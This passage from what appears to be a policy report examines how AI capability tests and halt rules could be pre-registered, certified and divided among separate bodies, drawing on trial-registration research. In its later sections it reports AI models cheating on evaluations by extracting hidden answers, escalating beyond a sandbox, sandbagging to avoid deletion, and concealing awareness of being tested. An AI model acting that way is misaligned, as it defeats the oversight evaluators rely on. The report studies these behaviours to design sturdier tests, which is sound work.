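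Registration could have this effect by stopping researchers from choosing their primary outcome at the end of a trial. A heart trial records many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes, blood pressure and artery width. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes that each have a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. In 12 of the 25 later trials, Kaplan and Irvin found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to make those measures the primary outcome, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, about the same as before 2000.

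But other things changed around 2000. The registry opened that year, and 18 of the 25 later trials had already started, so their researchers can only have registered them partway through. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The Institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they can't show registration caused the decline.

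Other medical evidence is mixed. Fang and Humphreys compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began requiring registration, and found no change near the cut-offs for significance. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias, the tendency of company-funded drug trials to favour the funder's product. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) reports both findings in its review of earlier work. Oostrom's finding is more relevant to halts, because a developer that helps test its own model is in much the same position as a company that funds a trial of its own drug.

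### When reviewers approve the plan first

Psychologists have a stricter format called the registered report. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and if the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. After that, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers can make only minor changes to the protocol, and only with the editor's approval. They may still add exploratory analyses. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

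*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Some of this gap arises because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, which people often do because they doubt the original result. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* (2019), an earlier version of the comparison with a slightly different sample, found that 42 of 68 registered reports repeated previous work, while none of the ordinary papers did. Among the 26 registered reports on original questions, 54% supported their hypothesis, still about 42 percentage points below the rate for ordinary papers.

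O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found a still smaller gap using closer matching. She paired each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journals and period, and counted every hypothesis in a paper instead of only the first. Among papers that stated any hypotheses, the average share with at least partial support was 46% in registered reports and 78% in ordinary papers. The change in publishing procedure may not explain all of this large difference, since researchers who choose the format may also differ from those who don't.

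In a registered report, reviewers can send the plan back, and the journal promises to publish whatever the result. These studies can't separate the effects of the two safeguards. A halt rule could copy the review of the plan. The promise to publish works differently, because it leaves a researcher with little to lose if the hypothesis fails, and no such promise can make a developer indifferent to a halt. The success of registered reports is therefore encouraging for halt tests, but approval of the plan alone would probably achieve less.

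### What careful researchers would have done anyway

Ordinary registration has neither safeguard, and its effects are much harder to find. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same years, leaving out registered reports. On average, 69% of the results in the registered studies were positive, against 68% in the others. Effects were a little smaller in the registered studies, but the difference could have been due to chance. Vaccaro reads the early evidence as a sign that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but several of the comparisons that support this view include registered reports.

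The registered studies did look better in other ways. Their median sample was 216 people, against 116, and 55% of them included a calculation of how many participants they needed, against 23%. Registration may explain some of this, since many registration forms ask for that calculation. But researchers chose whether to register, and those who did may have been more conscientious to begin with and might have recruited larger samples anyway.

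The larger samples could also have hidden a fall in false positives. Bigger studies detect more real effects, which could have kept the overall share of positive results unchanged. Van den Akker and colleagues still found no difference after adjusting for sample size, so this is probably not the main explanation.

Economics offers a useful comparison because researchers can register a trial with the American Economic Association by giving a few basic facts, without submitting an analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of these trials before the trials ended, 44 of them with an analysis plan.

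The team looked for signs of p-hacking with a caliper test, which compares how many results fall just above and just below the line for statistical significance. Results have no natural reason to cluster just above the line, so an excess there suggests that researchers or journals have been selecting results. Registered and unregistered trials had almost the same share of results just above the 5% line, but among registered trials, the share was about 10 percentage points lower for those with an analysis plan. In registered trials without a plan, significant results were an estimated 2.09 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones, compared with 1.38 times in those with a plan.

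This is the best evidence that the detail of a plan matters more than the act of registering, but it is fragile. The difference disappears at the 10% line, and Brodeur and colleagues had not registered this part of their own analysis. More awkwardly, trials with a plan did not do significantly better than unregistered trials. Some researchers may file a skeletal registration to look credible, which would make the group that registered without a plan unusually bad, or the groups may differ in ways the data don't capture.

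Brodeur and colleagues also warn that plans might work less well if journals made them compulsory. Economists who now volunteer a detailed plan probably intend to follow it, but a developer facing a halt rule would submit one because it had to, and would have a strong incentive to keep it vague. A regulator also couldn't rely on a caliper test to catch developers whose scores cluster just below the halt threshold. Brodeur and colleagues had 1,164 results near the significance threshold when they compared trials with and without plans, far more than a halt rule is likely to produce.

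### Switched outcomes and silent changes

Many researchers who register a plan don't follow it, including those who publish in the most prestigious medical journals. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial published in five leading journals over six weeks against its registry entry or protocol. They sent the journal a correction letter whenever the reported outcomes didn't match. Of 67 trials, 58 needed a letter. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the published papers left out 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial. The count includes secondary outcomes, so many of the switches may not have affected a trial's main conclusion.

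All five journals endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to explain changes to a trial's outcomes, yet they published only 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues studied the replies from the trial researchers. Some of these researchers thought it acceptable to specify outcomes after a trial had begun, and some argued that readers should trust them.

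Anyone could have found these discrepancies by comparing two public documents. The COMPare team did so and reported them within weeks, but it had no power to correct the papers, and the editors, who did, often chose not to. A public halt plan could fail in the same way. Critics might show that an evaluator had dropped ten tasks in violation of the plan, but training would continue unless the rule required someone to act on the complaint.

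In *Comparing Dream to Reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes, Tuerlinckx and Vanpaemel found a similar pattern in psychology. They examined the 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two followed their plan completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. The deviations mostly concerned sample size, exclusions and statistical analysis. In a halt test, the equivalents would be the number of tasks, the choice of which tasks to exclude and the decision rule. Changing any of these can move a score across the trigger.

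Practice doesn't seem to have improved much since. Clayson's team scored how well 92 published papers, including some registered reports, matched their registrations on eight points such as sample size and exclusion rules. Only 15 matched completely, and the average match was 60%, according to The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy*.

None of these counts shows how many deviations were dishonest or changed a conclusion. Some deviations are trivial, such as a psychologist recruiting 197 people instead of the planned 200. But readers can judge whether a deviation matters only if they know about it, and for most of these papers they would have had to look it up themselves.

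### Plans too vague to break

Some researchers keep to their plan only because it rules out so little. *Ensuring the Quality and Specificity of Preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared 53 plans from each of two registration formats on the Open Science Framework. One format gave researchers little guidance. The other asked detailed questions, and an independent reviewer checked that the answers were complete. The detailed format restricted researchers' choices more. In a random pair of plans, one from each format, the chance that the detailed one is stricter exceeds the chance of the reverse by 49 percentage points. But neither format closed off every choice, and coders who read the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

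Under the standard described earlier, two people who work independently from a halt plan should arrive at the same score. Most of these plans would not have met it, because two readers couldn't even agree on how many claims they were meant to check.

A vague plan can also appear to have been followed more closely. An economist who registers "health outcomes" instead of the incidence of cardiac arrest can report almost any medical result and claim to have planned it. Brodeur and colleagues found that 74% of published results matched an outcome in the plan when the plan was vague, against 68% when it was specific. A regulator that judged evaluators by how rarely they deviated from their plans would therefore reward those who wrote the vaguest ones.

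O'Mahony's findings suggest that carefully reviewing a plan before the study is not enough to expose its gaps. She expected hypotheses to be easier to identify in registered reports than in ordinary papers, because reviewers had examined them in advance, but she found no difference. On average, 69% of the hypotheses in registered reports were clearly identifiable, against 68% in ordinary papers. She measured whether a reader could find a hypothesis, not whether it was precise, so reviewers may have improved plans in ways she didn't record.

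A reviewer could instead try out a halt plan on invented records of a test run, with a crashed server, a leaked answer and a model that refuses 30 tasks. The reviewer would give the records and the plan to two people and ask each to calculate the score. If one gets 51% and the other 49%, the plan leaves too much open to interpretation. This would take very little work compared with the real test, and the reviewer could do it before anyone has a real score to protect.

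### The special protocol assessment

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) special protocol assessment is the nearest legal equivalent to a binding test plan. A company sends the agency the protocol for a trial, usually one of the large final trials meant to show that a drug works, with specific questions about its design. The agency aims to reply within 45 days. If the company and the agency agree on the trial's design and size, the agency puts the agreement in writing. Congress gave these agreements legal force in the FDA Modernization Act of 1997, which also created ClinicalTrials.gov.

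Once the trial has begun, the law allows a change to the agreement only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides that a "substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug has emerged since testing began. The director must put the decision in writing and offer the company a meeting to discuss it, but doesn't need consent from the company or an outsider. The law doesn't define a substantial issue. Under the agency's guidance, an agreement also no longer binds the FDA if the company departs from the protocol or supplied false or incomplete information. An agreement doesn't guarantee approval, because the agency still has to judge the results.

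The case of the drug company Amarin shows how much the second exception allows. Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified fish-oil capsule that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In 2009 it agreed with the FDA on the design of a trial called ANCHOR, for patients who took statins and still had high triglycerides. Success meant a fall in triglycerides, since a trial that counted heart attacks and strokes would have taken many more years. ANCHOR met its goal in 2011. Among its 702 patients, the higher dose lowered triglycerides by 21.5% compared with placebo.

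Meanwhile, other researchers were finding reasons to doubt that measure. ACCORD-Lipid and AIM-HIGH, both among the null results that Kaplan and Irvin list, tested other triglyceride-lowering drugs in patients on statins. Neither drug significantly reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events, and a third trial, HPS2-THRIVE, was also disappointing. In October 2013 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 against approving Vascepa for the wider group of patients. About two weeks later the agency cancelled the ANCHOR agreement, saying these trials had raised a substantial scientific issue. Amarin appealed within the agency and lost.

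The agency had a serious scientific argument, and it was probably right to suspect that triglycerides were a poor stand-in for heart attacks. Another triglyceride-lowering drug also failed to prevent heart attacks and strokes in a later trial, PROMINENT, reported in 2022. But REDUCE-IT, a trial of Vascepa in 8,179 patients, found in 2018 that the drug cut the risk of major cardiovascular events by about 25%, and the FDA approved it for that purpose the following year.

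Even so, the case shows how an exception can restore the discretion that an agreement was meant to remove. The agreement was supposed to settle the most debatable choice in ANCHOR, which was to treat lower triglycerides as evidence of benefit. The exception let the FDA reopen that choice after it knew the trial had succeeded. The head of the division that would rule on the drug also decided whether the exception applied. ACCORD-Lipid had appeared in March 2010, a year before ANCHOR's results and more than three years before the agency cancelled the agreement. If the FDA had raised the problem then, nobody could have suspected it of reacting to ANCHOR's results.

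Cancellations seem to be rare, so most of these agreements probably hold. But the FDA reviews many drugs, and a company that loses one agreement can still run another trial. A halt rule might face its first hard case within a year, with one model and an enormous amount of money at stake. If the test plan contained a clause about substantial scientific issues, the developer's lawyers would try to use that clause first. They would probably find an issue to cite, because researchers publish criticisms of almost every well-known AI benchmark.

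### When a halt plan may change

A halt rule can't do without exceptions, since servers fail and tasks leak. It can decide in advance who may approve a change, for what reasons and at what point. The third matters most, because a person who hasn't seen the score can't adjust their decision to suit it. One possible set of rules is the following:

| When the problem comes up | Who may approve a change | Acceptable grounds |
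|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Whoever approved the plan | Any stated reason, with a new date on the plan |
| During the run, with scores hidden | Someone outside both the developer and the evaluator | Faults on a registered list, such as a server failure or a missing tool |
| After anyone has seen the score | Nobody | None, though a serious fault can lead to a new registered test |

Registered reports already work roughly like the middle row, with the editor as the outsider, although an editor doesn't always know whether the authors have looked at their data. Which body should be the outsider in a halt test depends on how the rule divides the other duties. That body needs to be required to rule on each request within a few days and publish its reasons. Otherwise it could ignore a complaint, as several of the journals in COMPare did.

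The grounds should describe events that two people could check in the same way. "The command line did not load" is a usable ground, while "the test no longer reflects the current science" is much like the FDA's exception. A deadline would also help. If the developer learns before the run that some tasks have leaked, it should have to say so within a week or lose the right to raise it. Otherwise, it could withhold the complaint and use it only if the score was bad.

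Researchers who depart from a registered plan can show whether the change mattered by reporting the result with and without it. Van den Akker and colleagues did this when they realised that their plan made one comparison unfair. The p-value was 0.96 with the change and 0.98 without it, so readers did not need to worry about why they had made it.

A rule that allows new tests after a serious fault also has to limit them. The model in the earlier example, which would solve 52% of the whole pool, has a 26% chance of scoring below 50% in a single run. If its developer can demand a second run after every unwelcome score, and the second score replaces the first, the chance of escaping the halt rises to 1 − 0.74², or 45%. Pooling the two runs lowers that to about 33%. The chance returns to 26% only if the approver decides whether the first run was faulty without knowing how the model scored.

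## Setting the effort and burden of proof when a low score suits the developer

Researchers adopted pre-registration mainly to prevent false positives, in which a study reports an effect that does not exist. They have little reason to run a sloppy study on purpose, because noisy measurements and small samples tend to hide real effects and leave researchers with nothing to report.

A developer facing a halt benefits if the test misses an ability that the model has, and careless testing makes such a false negative more likely. Pre-registration does not prevent this, because an evaluator can follow a weak plan exactly, as in the example of o3's low reasoning setting.

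Drug regulators have a similar problem with non-inferiority trials, in which a company tries to show that its drug is not much worse than an existing one. If patients forget their pills or doctors measure badly, the two drugs look alike, and the company gets the result it wants. Under ICH E10, the international guideline on control groups, the company should therefore provide evidence that the trial could have told an effective drug from a less effective one. A halt plan needs similar evidence about its tests.

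Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. A model that solves a hacking task without cheating clearly has the ability, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have been given a poor prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have elicited all of those abilities. The independent evaluator METR (2026) had this problem when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 very hard software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to find its limit.

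### How hard the evaluator must try

A plan can set a floor on elicitation effort, such as a minimum number of attempts, a minimum token budget and a list of tools the model must have. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest setting the floor high enough that evaluators are better at finding dangerous abilities than the people who might exploit them. If the worry is criminal gangs, the evaluator should spend at least as much on elicitation as a gang could. Evaluators can also use things that a gang lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training, though they lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. The floor is harder to set for a hostile state, whose resources are secret. It is hardest to set for a model that might act on its own, because the model could use abilities that no human tester found.

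A more practical floor is the developer's own published score on a public benchmark. The developer had every reason to make that score as high as possible, so it is a good guide to what serious effort achieves. Before the halt test, the evaluator could run the planned set-up on the same benchmark. If the developer advertised 70% and the set-up reaches only 55%, the set-up isn't ready. The evaluator could also keep doubling the token budget on the tuning tasks until doubling it again barely improves the results.

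A minimum level of effort does not restrain a tester who wants a halt and is willing to do ten times as much, so the plan still needs to fix the total effort.

### Checking that the test can find the ability

An evaluator can put a lot of effort into a test that doesn't work, so a plan can also require a minimum power, which is the chance that the test detects the ability if the model has it. In the running example, a model that would solve 55% of the whole pool has a 93% chance of reaching the trigger on 200 tasks. For a model that would solve 52%, the chance is only 74%, and raising it to 95% would take more than 1,600 tasks. The plan should specify how far above the trigger a model has to be before the test must detect it reliably, because no test of practical size can do so for a model just over the line.

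These calculations assume that the test environment works. The UK's AI Security Institute once gave a model a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and triggered a security alert. A less persistent model might simply have scored zero, and a reader could have mistaken that score for a lack of skill.

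Evaluators can guard against this kind of error with a planted check. The simplest is a script that carries out a known solution to each task. If the script fails, the fault is in the environment. A stronger check, called a positive control, uses a reference model known to have the ability. If an older model solved 120 of 200 comparable tasks in an earlier, thorough test but solves only 80 with the new set-up, the evaluator should repair the set-up before testing the new model.

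In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows how a control affects the value of finding nothing as evidence. In a red-team evaluation, testers act as attackers trying to make a model do something harmful. Let *q*₁ be the chance that their procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the procedure finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, one failed attempt cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.85, it cuts them only to two thirds. Five independent failures of this second procedure are together slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first.

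Testers need a positive control to estimate *q*₁. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against them. A control can mislead, however. An old model that works quickly may do well under a short time limit that severely limits a newer model that takes longer over each task. The control may also perform as well as it can while the new model holds back.

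### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof determines whether the model passes. Under the simplest rule, the model passes if it scores below 50%, so it may solve up to 99 of the 200 tasks. A stricter rule could require the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that the model would solve less than half of the whole pool of tasks. This standard is one-sided because it guards only against the true rate being higher than the measured score.

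To find the limit, suppose the model's true rate is exactly 50%. It would solve 100 of the 200 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. About 5% of results would fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, and 100 − 1.645 × 7.07 is 88.4. The limit is therefore 88 solved tasks.

This calculation uses the normal approximation. The exact binomial calculation gives a 5.2% chance of solving 88 or fewer, so the exact limit is 87. A model that solved exactly 88 would pass under one formula and stop under the other, so the plan has to name the formula in advance.

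The burden could also lie with whoever wants the halt, who would have to show with the same confidence that the true rate is above 50%. That would take at least 112 solved tasks. The table gives the chance of a halt under each rule, using the normal approximation for the limits:

| Model's true rate | Developer must show it is below 50% (halt at 89 or more) | Score alone (halt at 100 or more) | Others must show it is above 50% (halt at 112 or more) |
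|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 45% | 58% | 9% | under 1% |
| 48% | 86% | 31% | 1% |
| 52% | 99% | 74% | 14% |
| 55% | over 99% | 93% | 42% |
| 60% | over 99% | over 99% | 89% |

Putting the burden on the developer cuts the chance that a 52% model avoids a halt from 26% to about 1%. But it also halts a 45% model more than half the time, though the rule was never meant to stop that model. With a larger test of 1,000 tasks, the limit rises to 473, or 47.3%, and the chance of halting a 45% model falls to about 7%. A developer with a safe model would then have a reason to pay for a large test. If those who want the halt bore the burden, a developer with a dangerous model would prefer a small test.

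The stricter burden accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. Suppose a model would solve 60% of the pool with enough time but only 40% under a short time limit. Under that limit, it would pass the 88-task rule 89% of the time. The developer should therefore also have to show that the set-up meets the effort floor and that the planted checks worked.

### When a danger is rare

A score of 50% makes little sense for outputs that should almost never occur, such as working instructions for a biological weapon. For these, an evaluator might make many attempts and report that none produced a dangerous output. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of producing one, the chance that *n* attempts produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

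The 95% upper bound is the rate of dangerous outputs, *p*, at which all *n* trials would be clean only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sixty clean trials therefore exclude only rates above about 5%, or one dangerous output in 20.

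Kaur applies this to existing safety tests. If a model passes all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the result rules out only failure rates above about 0.57%. A model that fails one in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 attempts at a rate of one in 1,000, and almost 30,000 at one in 10,000. At one in 10,000, a model that answers a million such requests a day would produce 100 dangerous outputs.

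Common dangers are much easier to test for. At a rate of 1%, 299 clean attempts are enough, so Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. For very rare dangers, though, enlarging the benchmark soon becomes impractical. Suppose regulators want to know whether a model produces dangerous outputs at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean attempts would not halve the odds in favour of the higher rate. Kaur thinks evaluators should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

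An evaluator can also make the number of attempts look larger than it is. Many benchmarks contain rewordings of the same request, which a model tends to treat alike. If 600 requests come in groups of 25 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they carry roughly as much information as 176 independent requests. By the rule of three, the upper bound then rises from 0.5% to about 1.7%. Kaur counts an expert's hundred messages as a single trial when each builds on the last reply.

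Kaur wants evaluators to register the types of harm, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment. The detectable rate matters most in a halt plan, because once an evaluator has written "this test can exclude rates above 5%", it is much harder to present 60 clean trials as proof of safety.

### Who may throw out a score

Even a strong test can produce a misleading score. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR's standard method does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and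 counting them as successes gave more than 270.

If a halt rule had set the trigger at 50 hours, the model could have continued under the standard method but would have been stopped under either of the others. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond its rivals'. That is reasonable for an advisory report, but under a halt rule it would replace the registered score with the evaluator's judgement. A plan can settle in advance how to count cheating, but it must also specify who may declare the whole result invalid.

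A model's awareness of being in a test is another possible ground. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses pre-release tests of recent models. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of the rounds of one alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in a test. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, so a model that suspects a test can do well by behaving better than usual. A capability test examines what a model can do, and a model that recognises one may try as hard as it would anywhere else. The 96% figure is therefore not evidence that Mythos 5.2's capability scores are too low.

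Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and few people have measured how much it does. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that the effect can be large. When peralice added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it measured behaviour, not ability.

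Some evidence suggests that models can underperform in capability tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers used extra training on invented documents to teach a model that evaluators would penalise high scores. Before and after this training, they gave it ordinary data-analysis questions with a note that good answers would count as a sign of dangerous ability. The model underperformed on 43% of the questions before the training and 96% after. The researchers created that incentive deliberately, so the result doesn't measure how often models hold back in real tests.

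If any sign of test awareness could void a score, an official who wanted a halt could throw out almost every pass. A developer could abuse the same rule by arguing that its model did something alarming only because it thought the situation was unreal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A halt plan could take a similar approach by letting test awareness void a low score but never a high one, because a model can hide a skill but can't solve tasks beyond its ability without cheating.

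The plan should also require evidence that the model's awareness of being tested lowered the score. An evaluator could label half the tasks as a dangerous-capability test, leave the other half unlabelled, and compare the results. With 100 tasks in each half, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a drop of 10 points could easily be chance. The comparison would also miss the effect if the model recognised the unlabelled tasks as a test.

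A model's written reasoning may not reveal much about whether it knows it is being tested. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access, which lets them inspect and alter a model's internal workings.

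The developer controls that access and has the most to gain from the ruling, so it should not make the ruling itself. It could submit evidence to an outsider who has not seen the score. The outsider could read the model's reasoning without knowing which answers were right, and check whether performance dropped by more than the registered margin. If it did, a new test would be registered and run, as after any other serious fault, with the same limit on repeats.

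### The cost of a needless halt

A needless halt costs the developer revenue, makes its customers wait for a better product, and may let a less careful competitor catch up. After several false alarms, politicians might also weaken or repeal the rule, leaving little or no protection when a dangerous model arrived.

Kaur gives a formula for weighing the two errors. If letting an unsafe model through is *L* times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, expected harm is lowest when the developer continues only if the probability that the model is unsafe is at most 1/(1 + *L*). That limit is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful and 5% if a missed danger is 19 times as harmful as a delay.

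For someone with no prior opinion about the model in the example, the 88-task limit therefore roughly matches a belief that a missed halt is 19 times as bad as a needless one. Using the score alone treats the two errors as equally bad, and requiring 112 solved tasks for a halt implies that a needless halt is 19 times as bad as a missed one. For rare outputs, Kaur calculates that someone who starts from even odds needs 915 clean attempts with *L* at 100, or 458 with *L* at 10, to be satisfied that the rate is 0.5% instead of 1%.

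Developers already set their own burden of proof. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. If a rule had required Anthropic to rule out CB-2 with high confidence, the same evidence might have stopped the release.

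McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose that developers reporting on chemical and biological tests state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Developers would also state what would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they had registered those conditions. Readers could then see the burden of proof, but the developer would still choose it.

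Whoever sets the burden of proof also needs to know how the rule's writers chose the trigger. If experts think the danger begins at 60% and the writers set the trigger at 50% to be safe, the 88-task limit adds a second margin of six points. An evaluator who counts only the best of several set-ups may add a third. Each precaution is defensible, but together they could halt a model that scores well below the level experts consider dangerous.

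Statisticians can work out how often each rule would stop a 45% model or miss a 52% one, but they can't calculate how many needless halts are worth accepting to prevent one missed danger, because that depends on how bad people think each error would be. Legislators or regulators have to decide this when they write the rule, preferably before anyone knows which company it will stop first.

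## Splitting test design, execution and certification among separate bodies

Once a legislature has settled the burden of proof, someone must write the test, run it and declare the result. An organisation that does all three can set a short time limit, count interrupted attempts as failures and certify its own score. Under separation of duties, anyone who wants a particular result has to persuade people who did not produce it to accept it. Companies protect their money in much the same way, by having one employee approve a payment and another send it.

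### What each body receives and passes on

For the 200-task test, three bodies could divide the work like this:

| Body | Receives | Decides | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The capability trigger and a description of the danger | Tasks, prompts, tools, budget and scoring | The registered plan, to both other bodies; the sealed tasks, to the evaluator |
| Evaluator | The plan, the tasks and the model | How to deal with problems during the run, within the plan | The record of every attempt, the log of deviations and the score |
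| Certifier | The plan from the designer; the records and score from the evaluator | Whether the evaluator followed the plan and whether the score reaches the trigger | A public declaration |

Suppose the evaluator removes ten tasks after the run to bring the score below the 50% halt threshold. The plan forbids removing tasks, and the certifier has both the plan and the full record, so it can restore them and declare a halt. The evaluator succeeds only if the certifier makes a mistake or agrees to ignore the removal.

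A designer who wants to prevent a halt can do so alone by setting too short a time limit in the test plan. The evaluator will apply the limit faithfully, and the certifier will confirm that the evaluator followed the plan. To stop this, the evaluator needs the right to object before the run, for example if the set-up fails its positive control.

Suppose each of the three bodies has an independent 10% chance of favouring the developer. If any one of them can swing the result alone, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% if a single body did everything. If it takes two of them, the chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Dividing the work therefore reduces bias only when another body can see and reverse each body's choices.

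The bodies also have to be independent of each other. If half of each body's 10% risk of favouring the developer comes from a shared source, such as a funder that pressures all three, the chance that at least two do so rises from 2.8% to about 6%.

### Why two regulators can be harder to bribe than one

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, gives a formal argument for dividing regulators. In their model, a legislature regulates a firm that knows its own costs better than anyone else. Regulators sometimes find proof of what the firm knows, and they can either report it, which costs the firm money, or conceal it in return for a bribe. To keep regulators honest, the legislature has to make reporting at least as rewarding as the bribe.

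A single regulator that holds all the evidence knows how much its silence is worth to the firm and can demand a bribe to match. Laffont and Martimort compare this with two regulators that each examine a different aspect of the firm's costs. Neither knows what the other has found, so neither knows exactly how much its own silence is worth. Some attempts at bribery then fail because the regulator and the firm can't agree on an amount, and the legislature can keep both regulators honest with smaller rewards.

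As a rough illustration of the effect in a halt test, suppose two evaluators test the same model for different dangers, either can trigger a halt, and escaping the halt is worth $1 billion to the developer. If the second evaluator has a 50% chance of triggering a halt anyway, the first one's silence is worth at most $500 million to the developer.

The result depends on the assumptions that the regulators care about money, can hide evidence but not forge it, and make no deals with each other. If they were honest, the legislature would gain nothing by dividing them. The model also treats the chance of finding evidence as outside the regulators' control, but an evaluator can lower that chance by using weak elicitation, so that it never produces a high score it would have to hide.

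The argument also fits a chain of designer, evaluator and certifier rather poorly, because a certifier who sees only what the evaluator sends has no evidence of its own. It better supports giving two evaluators separate access to the model. Even then, $500 million is far more than any government would pay an evaluator for honesty. A developer would probably not offer cash anyway, since it can legally offer future contracts, jobs and early access to its models.

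### Blame, delay and shared staff

Dividing the work makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad result, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. If a dangerous model passes, the body that designed the test can blame the way it was run, the body that ran it can say it followed the plan, and the certifier can say the records looked sound. People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, warned in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure for this reason, among others. One possible remedy is to make named officials sign for each step.

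Dividing the work among more bodies also takes more time. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months. If the designer, evaluator and certifier each take two weeks, they use up six of those eight or nine weeks. The designer can save some time by finishing before the model exists, but the evaluator and certifier have to wait for it.

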